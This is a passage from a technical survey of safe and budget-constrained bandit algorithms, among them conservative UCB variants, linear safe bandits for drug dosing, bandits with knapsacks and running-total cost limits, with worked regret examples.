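In the running example, with a checkpoint every ten rounds, the learner can try a new arm in round one and play the nine default rounds afterward instead of beforehand. With a checkpoint every 1,000 rounds, it can make 100 trials in a row, even if it counts the reward from each as zero.

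Once M exceeds the order of d²/(αμ₀)², ignoring logarithms, the extra term in the regret bound can disappear. This is consistent with the lower bound because, in a run that long, the ordinary regret from learning is already at least as large as the safety term. For K unrelated arms, the corresponding length is K/(αμ₀)², ignoring constants, or 1,600 rounds when K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05.

The learner has to know when the checks will come, or at least the shortest possible time between them. If the manager can check at any moment, the learner must meet the requirement in every round.

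### Protecting the money received

All the stochastic methods above protect expected reward. Du and colleagues instead protect the reward the learner actually receives, by allowing a trial only if the total would still meet the requirement after a reward of zero. Their wrapper, GenCB, adds this test to any standard bandit algorithm. The test uses no estimates, so noise cannot make it wrong. If rewards are low, the learner only has to return to the default until its total is far enough above the requirement for another trial.

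The default's reward can vary, as long as it always stays within a known range whose lower end is above zero. Nouli and colleagues' SHPRR algorithm also limits losses in received reward, but it cannot play the baseline, so after a run of bad luck it can recover only by playing the arms it is testing.

GenCB's extra expected regret does not depend on the length of the run. The proof, like the one for Conservative UCB, starts from the last default round. By then, m trials of other arms must have used up the slack from the default rounds. In expectation, m plays of the best arm would have added (Δ₀ + αμ₀)m to the slack. The learner falls short of that by the wrapped algorithm's regret and by noise, both of which grow more slowly than m. Beyond some value of m, the trials add more slack than they use, so the expected number of default rounds has a fixed limit.

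Under the usual choice δ = 1/n, the penalties of Conservative UCB and CLUCB both grow with n. Conservative UCB's penalty does so because it contains L, which grows with log n. GenCB's constant penalty can be large, however. For the problem with one arm at 0.6, three at 0.4 and a default at 0.5, GenCB's bound has a safety term of about 11,600 before constants, compared with 50L for Conservative UCB. With the looser of Wu and colleagues' formulas for L, GenCB's bound becomes better only after more than a trillion rounds.

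In practice GenCB has an advantage much sooner. Du and colleagues ran it with 24 to 144 arms, and its regret was much lower than Conservative UCB's because it played the default less. Like Garcelon and colleagues' test, GenCB counts the rewards received instead of adding up pessimistic estimates.

The experiments in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* also suggest that a loose safety constraint adds little regret. The extra regret was largest for small α and many items. With α of at least 0.05, or with only ten items, one of the two conservative learners matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart. Neither learner broke the constraint at any setting tested, but both had been tuned on separate runs to minimise regret while staying safe, so the results are weaker evidence about untuned learners.

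### When an adversary sets the rewards

The square in Wu and colleagues' adversarial penalty, KL²/(αμ₀)², comes from comparing two rates. After t rounds, a standard adversarial algorithm may be behind by about C√t, where C depends on K and logarithmic factors, while the constraint allows a loss of αμ₀t. The learner may need the default until the allowed loss exceeds C√t, at about t = (C/(αμ₀))², and may lose up to 1 per round until then. With random rewards, a default only slightly worse than the best arm loses little per round, but an adversary can change which arm is best and by how much.

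The bound is very loose. With four alternatives, αμ₀ = 0.05, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/n, its penalty term is about 90 million, although no learner can lose more than 10,000. Whether the square is necessary still appears to be open.

Recent progress has been on a different guarantee, a nearly constant limit on expected loss relative to a baseline. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) keeps that loss to at most 1 while limiting regret against the best fixed action to about √n/p. This requires a baseline that chooses every action with probability at least p. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average. With that strategy as the baseline, the learner can exploit a weak opponent while risking an expected loss of at most 1.

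The algorithm usually follows the baseline. With a small probability it follows a learning algorithm instead, and it doubles that probability whenever the baseline looks poor. By its own estimates, it can lose at most 1 to the baseline in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. It leaves each phase only after gaining at least as much as it could have lost in that phase. By the start of the third phase it has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 = 3, so its estimated total loss is at most 4 − 3 = 1.

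The baseline has to play every action so that its own rounds provide data on all of them. Lattimore had shown that when the default is a single action, no learner can keep its loss against the default below a constant and also have sublinear regret against every other action. A company with one existing website has such a default. The conservative constraint avoids the problem because the loss it allows, αμ₀t, grows every round.

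*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* extends the approach to actions made of several parts, such as routes made of roads. The baseline must use every road with some probability, but it need not use every route. The algorithm works without being given the length of the run, and its regret grows only polylogarithmically if the losses are random and one action is uniquely best. In exchange, the limit on expected loss grows with log n. Neither result settles Wu and colleagues' question, because both guarantees hold only on average, whereas theirs holds with certainty in every round.

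The table compares the methods, leaving out constants and most logarithms. H is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the suboptimal alternatives.

| Method | What it promises | What it must know | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | Expected total, every round, with probability 1−δ | Range of means; μ₀ optional | KL/(αμ₀) |
| Adversarial version (Wu and colleagues) | Received total, every round, with certainty | Default's fixed reward | KL²/(αμ₀)² |
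| CLUCB (Kazerouni and colleagues) | Expected total, every round, with probability 1−δ | Features, limit on size of θ, default's means | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) |
| Direct test (Garcelon and colleagues) | As CLUCB, or only at checkpoints | As CLUCB, plus checkpoint times | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀)²; can vanish with distant checkpoints |
| GenCB with UCB (Du and colleagues) | Received total, every round, with certainty | Default's constant reward or its range | HΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), independent of n |
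| Phased mixing (Müller and colleagues) | Expected loss to baseline at most 1 | Run length; baseline that plays every action | No separate term; total √n/p |
| Phased mixing for combined actions (*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*) | Expected loss to baseline of order log n | Baseline that uses every part | No separate term; total about √n |

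## How can every single action be kept safe under a linear constraint?

A learner under a per-round limit cannot save up slack for a risky trial. It needs good evidence that an action is safe before taking it for the first time. The linear model that CLUCB uses for rewards can supply this evidence when applied to costs. If the d features of an action x are, for example, the doses of d drugs, its expected cost is

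c(x) = φ_1·x_1 + … + φ_d·x_d

where the weights φ are unknown.

### From past costs to a safe set

The learner estimates φ by least squares with a small penalty. Its estimate φ̂ is the weight vector that minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed costs, plus λ times the vector's squared length. The penalty makes this estimate unique even when the learner has little data.

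How accurate φ̂ is depends on which actions the learner has tried. The matrix

V = λI + x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_{t−1}x_{t−1}ᵀ

summarises them, where I is the identity matrix. The plausible weights are those that satisfy

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ V (φ − φ̂) ≤ β²

They form the confidence ellipsoid, which is an oval when d is 2. Most researchers in this area take the radius β from a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011. If no action is longer than 1 and the true weights have length at most S, it is

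β = σ√(d·log((1 + (t−1)/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S

With probability at least 1−δ, the ellipsoid then contains the true weights in every round. The radius hardly grows. With σ = 0.1, d = 2, λ = 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.4 after 1,000 rounds and 1.6 after a million.

The highest cost that any weights in the ellipsoid give to action x is

φ̂ᵀx + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The certified safe set contains the actions for which this is at most τ. The second term is small in directions the learner has tested often. If λ = 1 and the learner has given a full dose of one drug 99 times and never given the other, V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the constraint value of a full dose is ten times as uncertain for the second drug as for the first.

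Suppose a dose x of a single drug has a true expected cost of 0.8x and the limit is 0.4, so the highest safe dose is 0.5. If the learner estimates the cost per unit at 0.8 with an error of at most 0.2, it has to allow for a cost of 1.0 per unit and can go no higher than 0.40. If the error is at most 0.05, it can go up to 0.47.

The dose always stays a little below 0.5, but the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the error. If the error falls as 1/√t, the total shortfall over T rounds is on the order of √T, the usual rate for learning without a constraint.

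Progress is slow when the learner has to start with low doses, because a lower dose has a smaller effect but the noise stays the same. In V, one trial at dose 0.4 gives as much information as sixteen trials at dose 0.1.

### Why ordinary optimism can get stuck

With more than one direction to explore, choosing the most promising certified action is not enough. Suppose doctors can give drug A or drug B, but not both. Giving neither has zero cost and zero reward. The cost limit is again 0.4, and the maximum dose is 1. For each drug, the learner estimates a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.8 per unit. It has tested A often, so its reward and cost estimates for A are accurate to within 0.05. Its estimates for B are accurate only to within 0.4.

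The largest certified doses are 0.47 of A and 0.33 of B. At these doses, the highest plausible rewards are 0.49 and 0.47, so the learner gives A. Further trials raise A's highest plausible reward toward 0.5, while B's stays at 0.47 because the learner never tries it. If B's true cost is 0.5 per unit and its reward is 1, the best action is a dose of 0.8 of B. The learner then loses at least 0.3 in every round, so its regret is proportional to T.

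An unconstrained UCB learner avoids this trap because uncertainty always makes an option look better. Under a per-round limit, uncertainty also shrinks the set of actions the learner may try. Safe-LUCB, LC-LUCB and ROFUL are three algorithms that overcome this difficulty in different ways.

### Safe-LUCB explores first

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, tests all directions before it tries to earn much. It has two phases:

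1. For T′ rounds, it picks random actions from a small set that is safe for any weights of length at most S. In the one-drug example, if the learner knows that a unit costs at most 2, it can give doses up to 0.2 before it has any data.
2. It then computes the ellipsoid and the certified safe set in each round, and plays the certified action with the best plausible outcome.

The learner observes only the outcome it is trying to improve, never the cost. The expected outcome and the cost depend on the same unknown weights, and a known matrix relates the two. In a power grid, for example, the same unknown response of customers to prices might determine both the operator's expenses and the load on the lines. The method would not work for a drug whose side effects depend on different unknowns from its benefits.

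The analysis splits each round's regret in two. One part is the amount by which the chosen action's true value falls below its optimistic prediction, as in any UCB algorithm. The other, which the paper calls the "regret of safety", is the amount by which even that optimistic prediction falls below the best safe action's true value. Without a constraint, this second part is never positive, because the best action is always available. With the constraint, it can be positive, because the best safe action may lie outside the certified set.

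How much this matters depends on the optimal action's safety gap, the distance between its constraint value and the limit. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, a first phase of length logarithmic in T is enough to certify the optimal action as safe for the rest of the run. Regret is then of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the gap makes the first phase about four times as long.

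If the gap is zero, no amount of data certifies the optimal action exactly. Exploring for T′ rounds loses reward of order T′ and leaves an error of order 1/√T′, which can lose further reward of order T/√T′ over the rest of the run. The two losses balance when T′ is T^(2/3), so regret is also of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The zero-gap case is the important one because a positive gap is possible only if the best action would be the same without the constraint. The paper assumes a convex set of actions, so the learner can play any point on the line segment between two actions. If the best safe action had slack and a better but unsafe action existed, the learner could move slightly toward the better one and improve without breaking the limit, so the original action would not be the best safe one.

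A variant called GSLUCB estimates the gap as it runs and stops exploring once it has explored enough. It did better in simulations when the gap was positive but unknown, though the paper gives no separate regret bound for it. The paper left open whether the T^(2/3) regret could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) later reported a modified algorithm with regret of order √T·log T for this setting.

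### A larger bonus for uncertain rewards

Pacchiano and colleagues do without the separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, observes a reward and a cost after every action, each with its own unknown weights. It is also given a safe action x_0 with known reward r_0 and cost c_0. Mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

The analysis requires the set of actions to be star-convex around x_0, meaning that the learner can play any point on the straight line between x_0 and any available action. Doses of several drugs meet this condition if the learner can always give less. The set need not be convex, so doses of two drugs that doctors cannot combine also meet the condition.

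LC-LUCB picks the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward, but multiplies the usual uncertainty bonus by

1 + 2(1−r_0)/(τ−c_0)

The following example shows why this factor is large enough. Suppose the safe action x_0 has reward 0.4 and cost 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and the best action has reward 1 and cost 0.5. The ordinary confidence width at the best action is 0.15 for both reward and cost. The estimated cost can be too high by 0.15, and the upper bound adds another 0.15, so the learner may have to treat the best action as if its cost were 0.8. It can then certify only the action halfway between x_0 and the best one, since (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5.

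The halfway action has a true reward of 0.7, which is 0.3 less than the best. Its confidence width is 0.075, which the formula multiplies by 5 to give a bonus of 0.375. Even if the reward estimate is too low by 0.075, the halfway action still scores at least 0.7 − 0.075 + 0.375 = 1, as much as the best action's true reward. The action the learner plays must score at least as high. If that action turns out to be worse than the best one, the reason is uncertainty that playing it helps to reduce.

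LC-LUCB's regret is of order

(1 + (1−r_0)/(τ−c_0))·d√T

ignoring logarithms. In the example, the safety constraint triples the bound. If the known safe action cost 0.49, leaving a safety gap of only 0.01, it would multiply the bound by 61. A safe action that is already nearly optimal helps, because the learner loses little by staying close to it. If r_0 and c_0 are unknown, the learner can estimate them by playing x_0 for a while first.

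Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that, in long enough runs, every algorithm has regret on some problem of at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1−r_0)/(21(τ−c_0)²) )

where e is about 2.718. The second term reflects the difficulty of learning from small steps. If the safe action's gap is as small as a constant times 1/√T, this term grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can reliably learn.

For larger gaps, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With ten features, a million rounds, r_0 = 0.4 and a gap of 0.01, the constraint raises the lower bound only from about 169 to 286 but multiplies the upper bound by 61. The lower bound doesn't show that a small gap must multiply the whole √T term, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether its dependence on the gap is the best possible.

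An earlier algorithm, Safe-LTS, takes a similar approach with Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws random plausible weights and plays the certified action that is best under those weights. It draws them from a wider range than usual so that they are optimistic often enough. Its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T/τ when the safe action is zero, a factor of √d worse than LC-LUCB's. Pacchiano and colleagues compared the two in ten dimensions with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret at every limit, though each result averages only ten runs.

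LC-LUCB can be hard to compute because finding the action with the best score may be intractable, even in a convex set. The search is easy if the set consists of finitely many lines from x_0. The highest score on each line is at one of the two ends of its certified part, so the learner only has to compare those points.

### Choosing the direction first

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents ROFUL, an algorithm that avoids choosing a larger bonus in advance. It chooses an action's direction and length separately. For drugs, the direction is which drug or combination to give, and the length is the dose.

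ROFUL first finds the action with the highest plausible reward in an optimistic set, which contains every action that could plausibly be safe. That action may be unsafe, so the algorithm shortens it, keeping its direction, until it is certified safe. Some other algorithms use an optimistic set without shortening the action, so they allow small violations.

The table applies the methods to drugs A and B.

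| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest certified dose | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary optimism: score at that dose | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| LC-LUCB: score at that dose with larger bonus | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| ROFUL: largest dose that could be safe | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| ROFUL: score at that dose | 0.56 | 1.40 |

LC-LUCB and ROFUL both choose B and give the certified dose of 0.33, but they select B differently. LC-LUCB applies the same factor, here 6, throughout the run, whereas ROFUL uses an optimistic dose that gets closer to the certified one as data accumulate.

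ROFUL assumes that the zero action is safe, and its regret is of order d√T/b, where b is the constraint limit. Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a generic version of the larger-bonus method in two sets of 30 simulated problems. ROFUL did better on average when b was between 0.25 and 1. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more.

Separating direction from length also shows that the length is harder to finish learning. Suppose the best action beats every safe action in any other direction by at least Δ. ROFUL then chooses a wrong direction only about d²/(b²Δ²) times, ignoring logarithms. After finding the right direction, the learner has only one number left to learn, the maximum length. If it knows Δ, it can reduce its total regret to about d²/Δ + √T for a fixed b. The √T term comes from approaching the limit from below, as in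 the one-drug example, and no longer depends on the number of features.

### Unrelated arms and random mixtures

All these methods need intermediate actions, which don't exist when the K arms are unrelated. The learner can then learn about an arm's cost only by trying that arm, which may break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that in this case it is impossible to learn while keeping every action within the limit with high probability.

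They therefore weaken the promise. The learner picks arms at random, and the constraint applies to the expected cost of the random choice. Suppose the safe arm costs 0.2, the limit is 0.5 and the unknown arm costs at most 1. If the learner plays the unknown arm with probability p, the expected cost is at most

0.2(1−p) + 1·p

This is within the limit if p is at most 0.375, so the learner can start exploring in round one. If later data show that the arm costs at most 0.7, p can rise to 0.6.

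For unrelated arms, the algorithm OPB chooses the probabilities of playing each arm that give the highest optimistic reward while keeping the pessimistic cost within the limit. It never needs to randomise between more than two arms in a round. Its regret is of order (1 + (1−r_0)/(τ−c_0))√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. OPLB does the same for linear rewards and costs. It works with any set of actions, even one without the points between an action and the safe one, because it can randomise between those two instead. However, its calculations can be intractable.

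The mixture constraint gives individuals much weaker protection. Giving everyone half a dose and giving a random half of patients the full dose have the same expected cost in a linear model, but only the first keeps each patient's dose low. This difference remains even when the learner knows every cost exactly. Suppose the safe arm has reward 0.4 and cost 0.2, the other arm has reward 0.9 and cost 0.8, and the limit is 0.5. The best policy under the mixture constraint plays each arm half the time, for an average reward of 0.65, so half the patients keep receiving a treatment whose cost is far above the limit.

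### Matching a baseline in every round

A per-round constraint can also set a minimum reward. Khezeli and Bitar require the expected reward in each round to stay above a threshold somewhat below the baseline's. Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by blending a safe action and a random one into a single action, rather than choosing randomly between them, so every action it plays is safe.

In the simulation, the baseline's reward is 2.24 and the threshold is 80% of that. Given the known limit on the weights, SEGE can move up to 22.4% of the way from a safe action toward any randomly chosen point on the edge of the action set. It explores like this until it has enough data, then plays the action that looks best, provided that action's lower confidence bound is above the threshold. As the estimates improve, SEGE explores around better actions than the baseline. Its regret is of order √T·log T. In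 250 simulated runs it never broke the per-round limit, but at first its regret grew faster than that of CLUCB, whose constraint applies only to the running total.

A minimum based on a baseline is easier to satisfy than a separate limit on cost. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds the minimum by at least α times the baseline's reward. This margin, the optimal action's safety gap, is positive, and the learner can bound its size in advance.

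Moradipari and colleagues use this fact to reduce the number of cautious rounds from order √T to order log T. SEGE must keep adding random exploration because it otherwise plays the action that looks best on current estimates. The algorithms of Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling or UCB, which explore by themselves, so they need the random blend only until they can certify the optimal action. Total regret remains of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. A small α can still make the cautious phase long. If the learner cannot rule out that the baseline is already optimal, the bound on the phase's length grows as 1/α⁴.

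### Nonlinear costs and several learners

With nonlinear costs, a short step toward an unknown action may be more dangerous than a long one, so star-convexity no longer helps. Random mixtures still work because the expected cost of a random choice is the weighted average of the actions' costs. Pacchiano and colleagues use them in a nonlinear algorithm, OPNLB. Its regret depends on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each outcome can still be uncertain after the learner has fitted all the earlier ones.

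*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) removes this term. In every round, its algorithm fits a cost function to all past data and keeps every candidate whose predictions on those data are close to the fitted function's. It then chooses a mixture of actions that is safe under every remaining candidate. The constraint applies separately to each context, so in a medical trial a low risk for one patient cannot make up for a high risk to another.

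Regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms, if the possible reward and cost functions are not too varied and any average of two candidate cost functions is also a candidate. Hu and colleagues show that their assumption about costs already keeps the eluder dimension of the cost functions small, so most of the improvement comes from the reward side. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation because, for each new context, it recalculates what all its earlier policies would have done there. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 50 million policy calculations.

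Several learners can also share data. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025) study a network of N agents that all play the same action but receive different local rewards. Each agent can communicate only with its neighbours. Averaging their observations shrinks the noise term in the confidence radius by a factor of √N, so 16 agents cut it to a quarter.

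The agents have to repeat an action while they communicate. For 16 agents, after 100 episodes, communication takes 7 rounds if information spreads quickly through the network and 18 if it spreads slowly (0.5 and 0.9 on Afsharrad and colleagues' measure of connectivity). The minimum applies to the network's average reward, so one agent can still do very badly while another does well.

### Limits on the actual cost

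A limit on the actual cost in each round requires a further margin for noise. For a single round, the margin is σ√(2·log(1/δ)), where δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit. In the one-drug example, with σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.15. The expected cost must then stay below about 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the highest permitted dose falls from 0.5 to 0.31, even if the learner knows the cost per unit exactly. To keep the probability of any violation in 10,000 rounds below 5%, the dose would have to stay below 0.19.

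The learner earns less reward in every round than the best action under a limit on expected cost, however much data it has, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Its regret can be lower only when measured against the best action that also leaves the margin. With σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the margin is larger than the limit itself, and if the noise is the same at every dose, the learner cannot certify even a zero dose as safe. Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model avoids this problem because a zero dose has no cost.

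For yes-or-no harms, a limit on the expected cost and a limit on the actual cost mean very different things. In Hu and colleagues' example of a medical trial, the cost is 1 if a patient has an adverse event and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.1 on the expected cost allows a 10% risk of an event. If the same limit applies to the actual cost, any event exceeds it, so with δ = 0.01 the risk can be at most 1%.

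## How does a total budget differ from a limit on every action?

Under a total budget, the learner may choose even an action that uses a large share of the budget, as long as the total stays within it. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the standard model. Each pull of an arm gives a random reward and uses up a random amount of one or more resources. The reward and the amounts used all lie between 0 and 1, and their distribution depends only on the arm. Each resource has a budget, and play stops when any resource runs out.

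Time is one of the resources, with a budget of T rounds. The learner may also skip a round, which uses only time. For example, in a shop with limited stock, the arms are prices, and a sale at price p gives a reward of p and uses one item.

Keeping to the budget is easy, but using it well is hard. Each round uses at most one unit of a resource, so a learner that stops when less than one unit is left never exceeds the budget, however poor its estimates are.

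### Why the best policy mixes arms

In the earlier example of random mixtures, arm A has reward 0.4 and cost 0.2, and arm B has reward 0.9 and cost 0.8. Suppose the budget is 500 units for 1,000 rounds and, for simplicity, all outcomes equal their means.

| Policy | Rounds played | Units used | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Only B | 625 | 500 | 562.5 |
| 500 rounds of each | 1,000 | 500 | 650 |

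Playing only A leaves 300 units of the budget unused, and playing only B exhausts the budget with 375 rounds left. The mixture uses the whole budget and every round. B gives more reward per round and A gives more reward per unit of budget, so ranking the arms by either measure does not lead to the best policy.

A linear program finds the best mixture. Let n_a be the number of rounds given to arm a, with fractions allowed, r(a) its expected reward and c_i(a) its expected use of resource i. The program is to maximise

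r(1)·n_1 + … + r(K)·n_K

subject to

c_i(1)·n_1 + … + c_i(K)·n_K ≤ B_i for every resource i, including time

The linear program's value is the benchmark for bandits with knapsacks. It is at least OPT, the expected total reward of the best policy that knows every distribution and can change arms as the budgets run down. That policy may be very hard to compute, but the linear program is easy to solve once the means are known. The program always has an optimal solution that uses no more arms than there are resources. Time counts as a resource, so a problem with one budget and a time limit needs at most two arms.

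Mixing arms can earn much more than pulling only one. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d resources and d arms, in which each arm earns 1 per pull and uses one unit of its own resource. With B units of each resource, a learner that pulls only one arm earns B, while one that rotates through all the arms earns d times as much.

### One round with resource prices

The linear program also gives the value of one more unit of each resource. In the example, an extra unit would let the learner switch about 1.67 rounds from A to B, gaining 0.5 each time, so a unit is worth about 0.83. Subtracting the value of the resource used from the reward leaves about 0.23 for both arms, which is why the best policy can use both. An arm with reward 0.6 that uses 0.6 units would leave only 0.10, so each pull of it would lose about 0.13 compared with A or B.

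The learner doesn't know the right price, because the price depends on the unknown means. A primal-dual algorithm learns prices and arms together. LagrangeBwK, from Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, does this with two standard learning algorithms, one choosing arms and the other setting prices. A round might go as follows:

1. The current price is 0.50 per unit. At this price A is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, and B is worth 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50.
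2. The arm-choosing algorithm knows these values only from noisy past scores. It picks at random, favouring arms that have scored well. Suppose it picks B.
3. The learner observes a reward of 0.9 and a consumption of 0.8. The arm-choosing algorithm treats the score of 0.50, plus a constant that is the same for both arms, as an ordinary reward.
4. Spending the budget evenly would use 0.5 units a round. B used 0.3 more than that, so the price rises, to about 0.52 if the learning rate is 0.1. If the learner had picked A, the price would have fallen to about 0.48.

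Below a price of 0.83, B looks better, so the learner overspends and the price rises. Above 0.83, A looks better and the price falls. Over many rounds, the learner's average choice approaches the best mixture. (LagrangeBwK charges for one randomly drawn resource in each round, with time among them, so the prices here are averages over that draw.)

PrimalDualBwK, the earlier algorithm of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, divides an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward by the arm's weighted resource consumption, instead of subtracting the two, and picks the arm with the highest ratio. It raises a resource's weight exponentially as the learner uses that resource.

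### Why a small budget hurts

PrimalDualBwK's regret is of order

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B)

ignoring logarithms. B is the smallest budget, in units such that one pull uses at most one. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning about rewards. With ten arms and an OPT of 650, it is about 81. The second term is about 92 if B is 500, 291 if B is 50, and 650 if B is 10. At 650 the second term alone equals OPT, so the bound guarantees nothing.

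The example behind the lower bound shows where this term comes from. Every pull earns 1 and uses either one unit of the budget or nothing, but one arm uses a unit slightly less often than the others. To estimate how often an arm uses a unit, the learner has to see it happen several times, and the budget allows only B such observations across all arms. With 50 units and ten arms, the learner gets about five per arm, which leaves a relative error of about 45%. If the best arm's rate is lower by a similar percentage, the learner cannot reliably find that arm before the budget runs out. It then loses a similar share of OPT, which in general is about √(K/B).

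Random consumption can also end a run too early. Slivkins describes an optimistic algorithm that guards against this by reducing the budget it plans with by a fraction of about √(K/B). With ten arms, it holds back roughly 14% of a budget of 500 and 45% of a budget of 50.

LagrangeBwK is simpler to analyse than these algorithms, but its regret is of order (T/B)·√(KT). This is close to the best possible only if the budget B is a sizeable fraction of the number of rounds T.

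### When an adversary sets rewards and consumption

A learner without budgets can keep its regret to about √(KT) even if an adversary chooses the rewards. Adding budgets makes sublinear regret impossible in this setting, because the learner has to decide how much to save without knowing what rewards will be available later.

Immorlica and colleagues illustrate this with two arms and a budget equal to half the number of rounds, such as 500 units for 1,000 rounds. One arm does nothing. The other uses one unit per pull and earns 0.5 per pull in the first 500 rounds, then either 1 or nothing. If rewards rise, the best fixed mixture plays this arm half the time and earns 375. If rewards fall to zero, the best choice is to play it from the start, which earns 250. A learner that spends 400 units in the first half earns 300 in the first case and 200 in the second, which is 80% of those totals. Spending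 more or less in the first half lowers the percentage in one of the two cases.

The measure of success is therefore the competitive ratio, the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's, which is 5/4 here. Immorlica and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can keep this ratio below the order of log T, even with two arms and one resource. A version of LagrangeBwK achieves this order. Their benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms. Against a policy that knows every outcome in advance and switches arms freely, the ratio can be as bad as T/B². *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) shows that a constant ratio is possible if budgets grow at least in proportion to time. In all these cases the adversary can reduce the learner's reward but cannot force the learner over budget, because the learner can stop.

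### Limiting the total at every moment

A total budget allows the learner to spend everything early. A satellite that runs on solar power cannot do that, because it can use only the energy it has collected so far. A running-total constraint covers such cases by limiting the sum after every round. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, write it as

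E[W_1 + … + W_τ] ≤ 0 for every τ from 1 to T

where W_t is the cost in round t minus the limit. With a limit of 0.5, A has an expected W of −0.3 and B of +0.3. Play continues even if the total exceeds the limit.

The algorithm keeps a running total Q for each constraint and gives that constraint a weight of Q/V_t, where V_t grows in proportion to √t. It plays the action with the highest score, which is the optimistic reward estimate minus the weighted W. It then adds W_t and a small margin ε_t to Q, resetting Q to zero if the result is negative. In the example, the two arms again score equally when the weight is 0.83.

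After τ rounds, regret is of order

(m^(3/4)/γ + d)·√τ

ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of constraints and d the number of reward features. The number γ is Slater's constant, meaning that some mixture of actions keeps every expected cost at least γ below its limit. The learner has to know γ but need not know which mixture achieves it.

After an initial period, the expected total stays within the limit because of the margins, each of which is proportional to 1/√t. The debt includes these margins, so the expected total of the W_t is at most the expected debt minus the sum of the margins. With one constraint, the margins add up to about 4.9√τ over τ rounds, while the expected debt is at most about 3.3√τ plus a constant. The difference therefore eventually becomes negative and stays negative.

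The length of the initial period does not depend on T, but the proof's constants allow it to last about a million rounds with one constraint and γ = 0.3, as in the example. Liu and colleagues also simulated the algorithm using hospital data, assigning patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In the run they show, violations ended within 32 to 54 rounds, although the settings differed from those in the theorem.

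The result also assumes that the learner sees the current round's cost for every action before it chooses. If it sees costs only afterwards, Liu and colleagues need to assume that costs are linear in known features, and the initial period grows with log²T. This growth is still slow, but the learner has no guarantee in the early rounds, when it knows least about which actions are costly.

*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) removes the initial period. It requires that the actual total cost after t rounds never exceed ct, where c is the allowance per round. The learner skips a round whenever a cost of 1 would break this limit, so the limit holds with certainty. With c = 0.5, it skips round one and can try any arm in round two, much as a conservative learner plays its default until its budget allows a trial.

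An ordinary knapsack algorithm with this rule added skips many rounds because it tends to stay close to the limit, where it seldom has a full unit of budget left. Elumar and colleagues' algorithm, SUAK, targets a level slightly below the limit and builds up a reserve that grows with log t. In ten simulated runs of 500,000 rounds with three arms, SUAK skipped far fewer rounds than the simple version and had lower regret.

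For any fixed problem, SUAK's regret is of order K·log T, even when measured against the best mixture that the looser total budget allows. Elumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on K and T in general. Kumar and Kleinberg obtained logarithmic regret in 2022 for a broader model that covers this one, but their algorithm must be given T and assumes that the best mixture is unique.

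SUAK has a different weakness. Its bound contains the factor 1/g³, where g is the smallest distance between any arm's mean cost and c. If g falls from 0.3 to 0.01, this factor becomes 27,000 times larger, even if the arm with mean cost closest to c is not part of the best mixture.

### When savings should count

A total budget or a running total limits only the sum of costs, so cautious rounds can offset dangerous ones. With a running limit of 0.5 per round, 100 rounds of arm A, at a cost of 0.2 each, leave 30 units unused. The learner could then play an arm with a cost of 1 for 60 rounds in a row without exceeding the limit.

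A total budget is reasonable for money, stock or battery energy, because a unit the learner saves today is still there tomorrow. It is less suitable for nursing time, since an unused hour on Monday cannot help a patient on Tuesday.

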